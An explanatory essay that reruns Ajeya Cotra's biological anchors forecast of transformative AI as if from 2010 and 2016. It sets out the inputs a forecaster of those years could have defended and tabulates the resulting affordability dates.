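# What the biological anchors model would have forecast from 2010 or 2016

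## How the biological anchors method arrives at a date

The biological anchors method is a way to forecast when the world could have transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. It assumes that the limiting factor is computation. A forecaster first uses quantities from biology, such as the computation in a human brain, to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system, then works out in which year somebody could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra developed the method at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Her main version gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052.

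Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, credits the report with predicting the AI boom but says a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible. A hindcast can help locate the error. This means running the model as if from an earlier year, the vantage year, using only what a forecaster could have known then, and comparing the output with what followed. Nobody seems to have published a hindcast of Cotra's model from 2010 or 2016, so the calculations for those years are new, as are the simplified ones for 2020 below, and every step is shown.

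### Training runs and the four inputs

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers feed data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters until the outputs improve. The size of the run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. AlphaStar, which the company DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and cost roughly $1 million by Cotra's estimate. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and three are a factor of 1,000.

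The forecast needs four inputs.

- The computing requirement is the number of FLOP it takes to train a transformative model with the algorithms of a stated year. Nobody knows this number, so Cotra expresses it as a probability distribution.
- Price-performance is the number of FLOP that one dollar buys.
- Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
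- The training budget is the money that goes on computation for the single most expensive training run. Cotra calls her forecast of it "willingness to spend".

### The computing requirement

An anchor is a biological quantity used to guide the guess about the requirement. Cotra uses six, and their medians lie as much as thirteen orders of magnitude apart. She weights each anchor by her probability that the true requirement for 2020 algorithms is distributed roughly as that anchor implies.

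| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
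| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement larger than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are direct totals of computation. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplies the brain's computing power, about 1e15 FLOP per second, by a billion seconds to get 1e24 FLOP. She then raises the median by three orders of magnitude, partly because machine learning systems need far more data than a child does. For the evolution anchor, she assumes about 1e21 creatures alive at any time over about 1e16 seconds, each with the computing power of a nematode worm (some 10,000 FLOP per second).

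The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight between them, and they rest on a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. The last term, K·P^α, is the number of data points, each one horizon long, needed to train a model with P parameters. Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α in a worked example, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

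Her example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She supposes it needs 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second (between a bee and a mouse), and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. The number of data points is then 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8, or about 6.5e10. Multiplying this by the FLOP per subjective second and the horizon in seconds gives about 2e25 FLOP. (Her report has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but her total follows from 3e9.) At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that run would have cost $200 million in 2020.

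For a transformative model the numbers are much larger. Cotra puts F at about 1e16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, to allow for architectures less efficient than nature's. She sets the parameter count about 30 times lower than F, at 3e14, because existing networks perform between one and a hundred operations per parameter each time they process an input. Her biggest source of uncertainty is the horizon. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that must learn new skills as efficiently as people do might need feedback over months or years, since evolution selected for that ability across whole generations. Cotra considers horizons from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years possible, and she divides this range into three bands of three orders of magnitude each for the short, medium and long horizon anchors.

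The medium band has a median horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. With the constants from the video game example, the formula gives 1e16 × 3.2e4 × 6.5e14, or about 2e35 FLOP. Cotra draws each factor from a distribution and gets a median of 3e34 FLOP for this anchor. The two figures differ by less than one order of magnitude, which is small by the standards of this exercise.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of about five years but only 7.5e8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact architecture. She finds the anchor more useful as a guess at how much of a model's training must involve long horizons.

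She then corrects for what had already happened by 2020. She reasons that if something like AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have already built a transformative model, or at least one with massive economic effects. So she sets the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to about zero, and reduces the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27 on a sliding scale. This raises the lifetime anchor's median from 1e27 to 1e28 and barely changes the anchors that require more compute.

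*Grokking bioanchors* (2022) is a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in computing. It gives the short horizon anchor a weight of 15% and the long horizon anchor 20%, the reverse of the weights in Cotra's text. It also lists the validity of the anchors as an open question.

### Price, algorithms and budget

Cotra estimates that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020. This corresponds to renting a V100, then a leading Nvidia chip, for about a dollar an hour and using about a third of its capacity. She calls the figure optimistic for 2020 and "definitely too optimistic" for earlier years.

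Cotra expects the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, a compromise between two past trends. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* quotes her as saying that prices halved every one to two years under Moore's law until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. She gave the older trend some weight because it had lasted longer and had continued through more than one change of hardware. She forecasts that prices will fall for about 50 years, or six orders of magnitude, and then level off.

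Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress halves the FLOP needed for a given result about every two to three years, depending on the anchor. This is slower than the halving time of 13 to 16 months that researchers had measured on narrow tasks. She also caps the total gain separately for each anchor.

Cotra expected the budget for a training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, doubling about every six months from AlphaStar's level. She chose the growth rate after 2025 so that the budget would reach about $100 billion by 2040, her guess at what a company could spend on the computation for one run if it saw a transformative model within reach. She also set a spending ceiling at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents. Once the budget reaches that ceiling, it can grow no faster than that economy, which she assumed grows by 3% a year.

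Cotra's text gives the budget's doubling time between 2025 and the ceiling as "about two years". *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists it as 2.5 years. That paper compares Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament, and Cotra reviewed the comparison before it was published. Both figures are fair roundings, because growth from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings of 2.3 years each. The calculations below use 2.5 years, though the choice makes almost no difference.

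### The simplified model

Price-performance, budget and algorithms combine into one quantity, effective compute: the FLOP that a training run uses, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. With 2020 as the base year, a run of 1e30 FLOP on algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 1e31. Base-10 logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log(effective compute) = log(FLOP per dollar) + log(training budget in dollars) + log(algorithmic gain since the base year)

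The affordability date is the first year in which this sum reaches the logarithm of the computing requirement. Every hindcast uses the same equation and changes only the inputs.

With Cotra's 2020 values, the logarithm of price-performance starts at 17 in 2020 and that of the budget at 9 in 2025. Halving costs every 2.5 years adds 0.301 ÷ 2.5, or 0.12, to the logarithm of price-performance each year. The budget term rises at the same rate until it reaches the ceiling. The algorithms term starts at zero in 2020 and also rises by 0.12 a year, using a halving time of 2.5 years, the middle of the two-to-three-year range. Until the budget reaches its ceiling, affordable effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold in a little under three years.

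This example uses a requirement of 1e35 FLOP, a round number near the middle of Cotra's distribution. The lifetime, short horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, and the medium horizon anchor brings the total to 65%, so the halfway point should fall around the medium horizon estimates.

| Year | Price-performance | Training budget | Algorithmic gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
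| 2025 | 17.6 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 27.2 |
| 2030 | 18.2 | 9.6 | 1.2 | 29.0 |
| 2035 | 18.8 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 30.8 |
| 2040 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| 2045 | 20.0 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 34.4 |
| 2047 | 20.3 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 35.2 |

In 2046 the sum is still 34.8, so the affordability date is 2047. The budget is then about $450 billion, slightly below the ceiling of 1% of American GDP. GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, and at 3% annual growth the ceiling reaches about $470 billion in 2047.

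If the budget doubles every two years instead, it reaches the ceiling in the early 2040s and stays there, and the date is still 2047. Algorithmic progress matters a little more. A halving time of two years brings the date forward to 2045, and three years moves it back to 2049.

### From one requirement to a median of 2052

Cotra's full model uses a distribution of compute requirements for each anchor rather than a single requirement. For each year, it takes the effective compute that the budget can buy, finds the share of each anchor's distribution below that amount, and adds up the shares according to their weights. The sum is the probability for that year, and the median is the year in which the probability passes 50%.

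The anchors spread those probabilities over decades. In the simplified model, the median becomes affordable in 2028 for the lifetime anchor, 2036 for the short horizon anchor, 2043 for the genome anchor, 2046 for the medium horizon anchor, 2059 for the long horizon anchor and about 2070 for the evolution anchor.

Part of the gap between 2047 and 2052 comes from the 10% of the weight not assigned to any anchor. Cotra assumes that if even the evolution anchor is too low, transformative AI does not arrive this century. Reaching 50% overall therefore requires covering about 56% of the probability assigned to the anchors.

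The limits on progress account for more of it, because they take effect at about the time the sum reaches 35. Once the budget reaches its ceiling, it adds only about 0.01 a year to the sum, down from 0.12. In the full model the slowdown begins earlier, because the budget's doubling time lengthens as the budget grows. Algorithmic gains also reach their caps. If the cap is three orders of magnitude, almost all growth from the late 2040s must come from cheaper hardware, and the next factor of ten takes seven or eight years. A requirement of 1e35 FLOP then becomes affordable in 2048, one of 3e35 in 2052 and one of 1e36 in 2056. Roughly tripling the requirement therefore delays the date by four years, compared with about a year in the 2030s.

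In Epoch AI's reproduction of the full model's output, the probability of transformative AI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 when she gave her own view. She also ran a conservative and an aggressive version. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review of several forecasts, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive version. The conservative median was 2090.

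Those alternative versions matter because the main one understates how uncertain the date is. As *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out, the main version uses a distribution more than twenty orders of magnitude wide for the requirement, but single best guesses for price-performance, algorithmic progress and the training budget. The spread around 2052 therefore reflects uncertainty about the anchors and almost none about those three inputs, which is a large omission. Hadshar kept the distribution of requirements, replaced the other inputs with the median forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), and got a median of about 2090.

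## Input values a forecaster could have defended in 2010 and 2016

The cut-off for each hindcast is the last day of its vantage year, 31 December 2010 or 31 December 2016. This rules out OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which measured how fast the computation in the largest training runs had grown since 2012. Using it would defeat the purpose of the hindcast, which is to find out how badly a forecaster would have misjudged that growth.

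Some facts, such as the price of a graphics card in 2015 or the hardware used in a published experiment, were public at the time, but nobody compiled them until years later. The inputs below use starting levels from these later compilations, because a diligent forecaster could have looked the facts up, but they don't use growth rates from them. This distinction is imperfect, since anyone who had collected enough training costs by 2016 could also have estimated a trend from them.

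Growth rates are in orders of magnitude per year, the unit of the model's equation. A quantity that grows tenfold in four years gains 0.25 a year, and one that doubles every two years gains 0.15.

### What a dollar bought

In April 2015 AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, compared the prices of several kinds of computing hardware. It republished the results with corrections in *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018). Prices are in dollars per GFLOPS, where one GFLOPS is a billion operations per second. The cheapest combinations of a graphics card and an ordinary processor cost about $3 per GFLOPS. Titan, an American supercomputer that also contained graphics cards, cost $5.51. Ordinary processors alone cost at least $11.

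Renting was far more expensive. A large Amazon server cost $1.17 an hour and delivered about 97.5 GFLOPS, which comes to $316 per GFLOPS over three years. Cheaper providers charged about half as much. AI Impacts doubted that staff, buildings and other costs included in a rental price could explain a gap of fifty times or more.

The model needs FLOP per dollar, so these prices have to be converted. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) supplies a simple formula:

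FLOP per dollar = (operations per second per dollar) × (share of capacity used) × (lifetime in seconds)

Epoch AI assumes that training uses 35% of the hardware's capacity and that the owner replaces the hardware after two years, or 6.3e7 seconds. Hardware at $1 per GFLOPS then yields 1e9 × 0.35 × 6.3e7, or about 2.2e16 FLOP per dollar, and hardware at $3 per GFLOPS yields 7e15. The Amazon server, also at 35% of its capacity, yields only 1e14, about 70 times less than the hardware at $3 per GFLOPS.

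A second discrepancy suggests that the price was lower. AI Impacts later found records implying that graphics cards had cost less than $1 per GFLOPS since 2008, and it could not explain the difference. Numerical precision is a likely cause. The 2015 figures come from benchmarks that use long, precise numbers, while the records found later give theoretical peak speeds for shorter ones. Some processors were up to 32 times slower at the more precise arithmetic, according to AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (2017). Neural networks mostly do not need the extra precision, so the lower figure is probably closer to what researchers paid. But a forecaster would have found the $3 figure in the most careful survey of the time.

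All the hindcasts therefore assume that the developer buys the hardware, that it runs at measured benchmark speed with 35% utilisation, and that it lasts two years. For 2016 this gives 7e15 FLOP per dollar, rounded up to 1e16 because prices had another twenty months to fall after the survey.

The 2010 figure takes more guesswork. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. They listed a small home-built cluster from 2007 at $48 per GFLOPS and the supercomputer Roadrunner at about $100 per GFLOPS in 2008. If prices fell tenfold every four years, those prices would be roughly $9 and $32 by 2010, or 2.6e15 and 7e14 FLOP per dollar. The hindcast uses 1e15.

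Cotra's 1e17 for 2020 comes from a rental price, but the price is so low that the figure is closer to this basis than to the 2015 servers. A tenfold error in the basis moves the affordability date by about two years while all the inputs grow at their central rates, and by more once the budget reaches its limit. Basing the 2016 value on rented servers would add about four years.

### How fast hardware prices would fall

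In 2010 the natural forecast was that Moore's law would continue. Strictly, Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for the falling price of computation. The price data available in 2010, collected in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), gave a wide range of rates. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2001 that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since 1940, and about every four years since 1980. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted trends to price data and found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years for general-purpose instructions and every 7.7 years for floating-point operations (FLOP). Their most recent data showed a tenfold gain every 3.5 years.

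A forecaster could also have argued for growth faster or slower than the trend. In a 2010 working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six long data series on information technology and rejected steady exponential growth in all of them, in favour of growth whose rate rises over time. In its 2010 roadmap, the semiconductor industry predicted that growth in transistor counts would slow at the end of 2013, according to the reference article *Moore's law*.

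For 2010, the central value is a tenfold gain every 5.6 years, or 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. The high value is the recent rate, a tenfold gain every 3.5 years (0.29), and the low value is the rate for floating-point operations, a tenfold gain every 7.7 years (0.13). Even the low value is slightly above the 0.12 that Cotra used ten years later.

By 2016 the doubts had become more specific. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially, but that processor clock speeds had stopped doing so in 2004 and memory per dollar was growing more slowly than before. They also warned about "dark silicon", the problem that a dense chip cannot power all its transistors at once without overheating. Their series rose tenfold every four years between 2000 and 2014. AI Impacts noticed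 that it seemed to fall sharply at the end and that it covered only ordinary processors.

In July 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that new generations of chips were arriving closer to every two and a half years than every two. Higginbotham (2015), in *Intel's tweaking Moore's Law, like Moore's Law still matters*, reported the remark and argued that the slowdown mattered less than it once would have, because much of the growing demand was for parallel computing, which graphics cards handled better than Intel's processors. A forecaster who expected AI to run on graphics cards had some reason to discount Intel's slowdown.

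The central value for 2016 is a doubling every two years, or 0.15. This almost exactly matches the recent rate for commodity computers that Shulman and Bostrom (2012) used in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, tenfold in 6.7 years. The high value continues the previous quarter century's trend of tenfold growth every four years (0.25). The low value assumes that the doubling time lengthens by another half year from Krzanich's figure, to three years (0.10).

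A forecaster in 2016 could not have used the AI Impacts claim that prices had recently been falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. The page is dated March 2015, but the claim rests on data up to 2017, so somebody must have added it later. Grace (2017) announced the finding on 26 November 2017, and even then called the slowdown tentative. Leaving it out makes little difference, because a tenfold fall every 12 years is 0.08 orders of magnitude a year, not far below the low value.

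### Algorithmic progress

In 2020 Cotra knew of two systematic measurements of algorithmic progress, and neither existed in 2010. A forecaster then did have a well-known example from optimisation. Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when the costs and limits are all linear. In December 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported a calculation by the mathematician Martin Grötschel that one planning problem had become about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. For mixed integer programming, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, Grötschel put the gain from better algorithms at a factor of about 30,000 between 1991 and 2008.

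The council concluded that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes that phrase as an example of the bold claims made about algorithms. Readers of the technology news site Slashdot (2010) were already arguing about the passage on Christmas Eve 2010, and one doubted that it was true "in any generic sense".

The doubt was reasonable. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes a test that produced almost the same figure for linear programming. The test ran several versions of one commercial program, on the same type of computer, on a single production-planning model with about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours, and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds. The total gain of 43,500-fold comes entirely from software,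 but it was measured on only one model. The evidence for integer programming is broader, because Bixby ran successive versions on 1,852 real problems and found a 29,530-fold gain between 1991 and 2007.

A 43,000-fold improvement over 15 years is 0.31 orders of magnitude a year, which halves the computation needed about every 12 months. The integer programming figure in the council's report works out to 0.26 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving every 14 months. The 2010 hindcast uses 0.30 as its high value.

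The low value is zero. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed this for brain emulation, letting models grow with computer power alone, and called it the conservative choice. The central value is 0.15, a halving every two years. This is half the optimisation rate, because nobody had shown that learning algorithms improved as planning software had, and the people who cited the planning figures had picked them because they were impressive.

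The 2016 forecaster had better evidence. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, had improved by only 5 to 15% a year in recent competitions, while some integer programming software had roughly doubled in speed every year. In chess and Go, hardware seemed to explain about half of the improvement and algorithms the rest. Progress in machine learning was the hardest to express as a rate, because the available results recorded accuracy but not the computation needed to reach it.

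Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, read these results as a halving of the computation needed every 13 to 36 months. His reading appeared in print only in 2020, in a passage by Cotra that Astral Codex Ten reprints, so strictly it came too late for a forecaster in 2010 or 2016. But Grace's own ratio gives nearly the same range. It runs from 0.075 a year (half of the central hardware rate for 2016) to 0.25 (all of the high rate). Christiano's range corresponds to 0.10 to 0.28. The hindcast uses his figures as the low and high values and keeps 0.15 in the middle.

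Researchers tend to improve whatever they can measure, so progress on well-defined benchmarks probably overstates progress on the abilities people care about. Grace gave this as a reason not to use a higher value, and Cotra later lowered her own estimate somewhat for much the same reason.

*Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Cotra's caps on the total gain from algorithms range from one to five orders of magnitude. A forecaster in 2016 could have supported a cap of this kind by citing Bixby, who noted that linear programming had made little progress since 2004, after gaining 4.6 orders of magnitude. Integer programming is a counterexample, with a gain of more than a millionfold since 1991 and no sign of stopping. The hindcasts cap the gain after the vantage year at five orders of magnitude, which takes 33 years to reach at the central rate.

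### Training budgets

As of 2010 or 2016, nobody seems to have published a list of the most expensive training runs. Epoch AI later reconstructed the costs by dividing the estimated FLOP of each system by the FLOP that a dollar spent on graphics cards would have bought. Its trend line for all notable systems begins in June 2009 at between 2 and 10 cents, depending on how one prices the cards. The line for unusually large systems begins in October 2015 at about $30,000. These estimates are rough. An alternative method, to which Epoch AI gives much less weight, prices the actual chips but covers only six large systems. It gives $200 for September 2016.

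The $30,000 figure relies on Epoch AI's pricing of graphics cards by their theoretical peak speed, which corresponds to less than $1 per GFLOPS. The hardware basis chosen above is $3 per GFLOPS, so the same run costs at least three times as much here, or roughly $100,000. This is the starting budget for 2016, and at 1e16 FLOP per dollar it pays for a run of 1e21 FLOP.

The reconstruction is less useful for 2010, because its figure of a few cents is the cost of a typical published system, while the model's input is the cost of the largest. The 2010 hindcast instead starts from a run of 1e18 FLOP costing about $1,000, which is the cost of ten weeks on a $10,000 workstation that lasts two years. This starting cost is a guess and is probably too high. Starting from $10 would delay the central date by about four years.

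The harder question is what a forecaster would have expected budgets to do next. Three paths seem believable.

On the flat path, the budget never grows. This was a normal assumption at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom asked in which year $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a brain emulation, assuming that only the price of hardware would change. In 2010 a forecaster had little reason to think that anyone would spend much more on training a neural network than a university department could afford.

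The central path is based on corporate research budgets. In the first half of the 2010s, the largest technology companies each spent on the order of $10 billion a year on research and development. One percent of that is $100 million, which is a large but not unreasonable amount to spend on a single experiment if the company expects a product to result. The experiment budget doubles every two years until it reaches $100 million, then grows by 3% a year, in line with the economy. It reaches that level in 2043 from the 2010 starting point and in 2036 from the 2016 one. The doubling time is the weakest number in this section because it is a judgement that isn't based on a series of past budgets.

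The high path ends in a national megaproject. Sandberg and Bostrom considered a "Manhattan project" for brain emulation that would spend $1 billion on computers. The actual Manhattan project and the Apollo project were much larger, each taking around 0.5% of American GDP for four years, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. Cotra doubled that share to get her ceiling of 1%, which the hindcasts also use. Her report came later, but forecasters in 2010 had access to the same history. On this path the budget grows tenfold every three years. It passes $1 billion in 2028 and reaches the ceiling, by then a little over $300 billion, in about 2036. The dates are the same whether the forecast starts in 2010 or 2016, because $1,000 in 2010 grows to $100,000 by 2016 at this rate.

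A forecaster could also have defended a sudden jump, because training runs in those years were limited by how much anyone wanted to spend on them. Titan cost about $97 million, which AI Impacts spreads over three years to get $4,000 an hour. A month on the machine would have cost about $3 million and, at 35% of its measured speed, supplied about 1.6e22 FLOP. That is 16 times the largest training run in the 2016 hindcast, on a computer that already existed.

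### The computing requirement before scaling laws

Cotra could base the data term in her training formula on scaling laws, the regularities found by training models of many sizes and measuring how performance changed. A forecaster in 2010 or 2016 had no such measurements for models of the relevant kind. The available literature was mostly about the speed of the brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec set the pattern for these forecasts in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated the computation needed to do the work of the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best, and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave 1e13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive around the same time. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) uses this as an example of how such forecasts go wrong. He argues that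 when strong AI arrives depends on the available computing power, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes given that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the computing power.

A forecaster in 2010 could already see part of this problem. Roadrunner had reached 1e15 operations per second in 2008, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and strong AI still did not exist.

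Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap was more careful, because it tied the requirement to the level of detail. A model that treats groups of neurons as units needs about 1e15 FLOP per second, a network of simplified individual neurons that send spikes to one another needs 1e18, and a model of the electrical behaviour of every small compartment of every neuron needs 1e22. The hardware trend mattered almost as much as the level of detail. The spiking network would become affordable on a $1 million budget in 2019 if prices followed the supercomputer trend, and in 2042 if they followed commodity computers. Other authors' guesses for the whole brain ranged from 1e12 to 1e28 operations per second.

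Engineers used similar numbers. *A real-time simulation of the human brain* was written some years before computers could perform 1e15 operations per second. It assumes ten instructions for each connection between neurons and estimates that the simulation would need 1e17 instructions per second. The processors would cost about $1 billion.

These figures are all speeds, but the model needs the total computation used in training. Brain emulation would not involve training, since it would copy a brain that had already learned. The simplest conversion, used in Cotra's lifetime anchor, is to multiply each speed by a billion seconds. This gives a low requirement for 2010 of 1e22 FLOP from Moravec's figure, a central one of 1e27 from the spiking network and a high one of 1e31 from the electrical model. These requirements leave out the three orders of magnitude that Cotra added, on the assumption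 that a machine would learn from experience as efficiently as a person does.

The 2016 forecaster could also have used Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems on a computer. They started from 1e19 insects with 1e5 neurons each and multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 1e16 FLOP per second, and even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

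The lower end of that range seems to be a mistake. The least demanding neuron models they mention need about 1 FLOP per second, and 1e25 neurons × 1e9 years of evolution per year of computing × 1 FLOP per second is 1e34 FLOP per second, not 1e31. Over a year of 3e7 seconds, that totals 3e41 FLOP, close to the median of 1e41 that Cotra gave her evolution anchor.

Engineers could probably do much better than this, because evolution was not aimed at intelligence and most selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers might lower the estimate by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good way to choose among these figures. The estimate could also be too low. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails to do so on nearly all others. If human intelligence took extraordinary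 luck, repeating the process once would probably not be enough to produce it again.

For the high requirement in 2016, the hindcast uses 1e41, the evolution estimate with the least compute per neuron and no savings. The central value is about 1e31, the logarithmic midpoint between the lifetime total of 1e27 and an evolution estimate of about 3e34. That evolution estimate assumes ordinary simple neurons, at 1,000 FLOP per second each, and savings of ten orders of magnitude. Another forecaster could easily have put the central value four orders of magnitude higher or lower.

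The low value follows Cotra's correction for runs that had already happened, which extended up to four orders of magnitude above the largest run. For 2016, a largest run of 1e21 FLOP gives a low value of 1e25. The same rule gives 1e22 for 2010, which happens to be Moravec's number.

These requirements differ so much from Cotra's that they could hide the effect of the other inputs, so the table also includes her requirement, the 1e35 FLOP used in the simplified model. That figure assumes 2020 algorithms, and a run with older algorithms would need more. At the central rate of 0.15 a year, it becomes 3e36 FLOP with 2010 algorithms and 4e35 with 2016 algorithms.

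### The inputs for the hindcasts

By 2016 a forecaster also had a precedent for treating such inputs as uncertain. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, forecast the arrival of brain emulation by drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times and counting the results. The low and high values below are simpler, marking the edges of what seems defensible without exact probabilities. High values make the affordability date earlier, except for the computing requirement, where they make it later. In every case hardware prices stop falling in 2070, when the fifty-year decline in Cotra's forecast ends.

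| Input | Vantage year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance at the start (FLOP per dollar) | 2010 | 1e15 | 1e15 | 1e15 |
| | 2016 | 1e16 | 1e16 | 1e16 |
| Growth in price-performance (orders of magnitude a year) | 2010 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| | 2016 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year, up to a total of five) | 2010 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
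| | 2016 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Training budget at the start | 2010 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| | 2016 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Growth of the training budget | Both | None | Doubles every two years to $100 million, then 3% a year | Tenfold every three years to 1% of American GDP, then 3% a year |
| Computing requirement from the literature of the time (FLOP) | 2010 | 1e22 | 1e27 | 1e31 |
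| | 2016 | 1e25 | 1e31 | 1e41 |
| Cotra's requirement, restated for older algorithms (FLOP) | 2010 | – | 3e36 | – |
| | 2016 | – | 4e35 | – |

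## Running the model from 2010 and from 2016

The first set of hindcasts keeps Cotra's requirement of 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so only the other three inputs differ from the 2020 forecast. With the algorithms of the earlier years, the requirement is equivalent to 3e36 FLOP in 2010 and 4e35 FLOP in 2016 (base-10 logarithms of 36.5 and 35.6).

### Dates with Cotra's requirement

The 2010 hindcast starts from a run of 1e18 FLOP, which leaves 18.5 orders of magnitude to cover. With the central inputs, the sum grows as follows.

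| Year | Price-performance | Training budget | Algorithmic gain since 2010 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 18.00 |
| 2020 | 16.80 | 4.51 | 1.50 | 22.81 |
| 2030 | 18.60 | 6.01 | 3.00 | 27.61 |
| 2040 | 20.40 | 7.52 | 4.50 | 32.42 |
| 2043 | 20.94 | 7.97 | 4.95 | 33.86 |
| 2050 | 22.20 | 8.09 | 5.00 | 35.29 |
| 2056 | 23.28 | 8.16 | 5.00 | 36.44 |
| 2057 | 23.46 | 8.18 | 5.00 | 36.64 |

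Until 2043 the sum rises by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, with 0.18 from hardware and 0.15 each from the budget and algorithms. Then, at almost the same time, the budget reaches $100 million, after which it grows only as fast as the economy, and algorithmic progress reaches its limit of five orders of magnitude. From then on the sum rises by about 0.19 a year, nearly all of it from cheaper hardware. The last 2.6 orders of magnitude take 14 years, which puts the affordability date at 2057, when the run would cost about $150 million.

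In the 2016 hindcast, the sum starts at 21, which is 14.6 orders of magnitude below the requirement. It rises by 0.45 a year until 2036, when it reaches 30.0 and the budget reaches $100 million. It then rises by 0.31 a year until algorithms reach their limit in 2049, and by 0.16 a year after that. In 2058 it is 35.58, just short of the required 35.6, so the forecast date is 2059.

The next table shows how the forecast changes when one input or all three move to the edge of their defensible ranges. "Slow" means the low values from the input table, and "fast" means the high ones.

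| Inputs | From 2010 | From 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All three slow | Never | Never |
| All three central | 2057 | 2059 |
| All three fast | 2032 | 2033 |
| Central, but the budget never grows | Never | Never |
| Central, but the budget climbs to 1% of GDP | 2041 | 2043 |
| Central, but slow hardware progress | 2098 | After 2100 |
| Central, but fast hardware progress | 2042 | 2045 |
| Central, but slow algorithmic progress | After 2100 | 2062 |
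| Central, but fast algorithmic progress | 2057 | 2059 |

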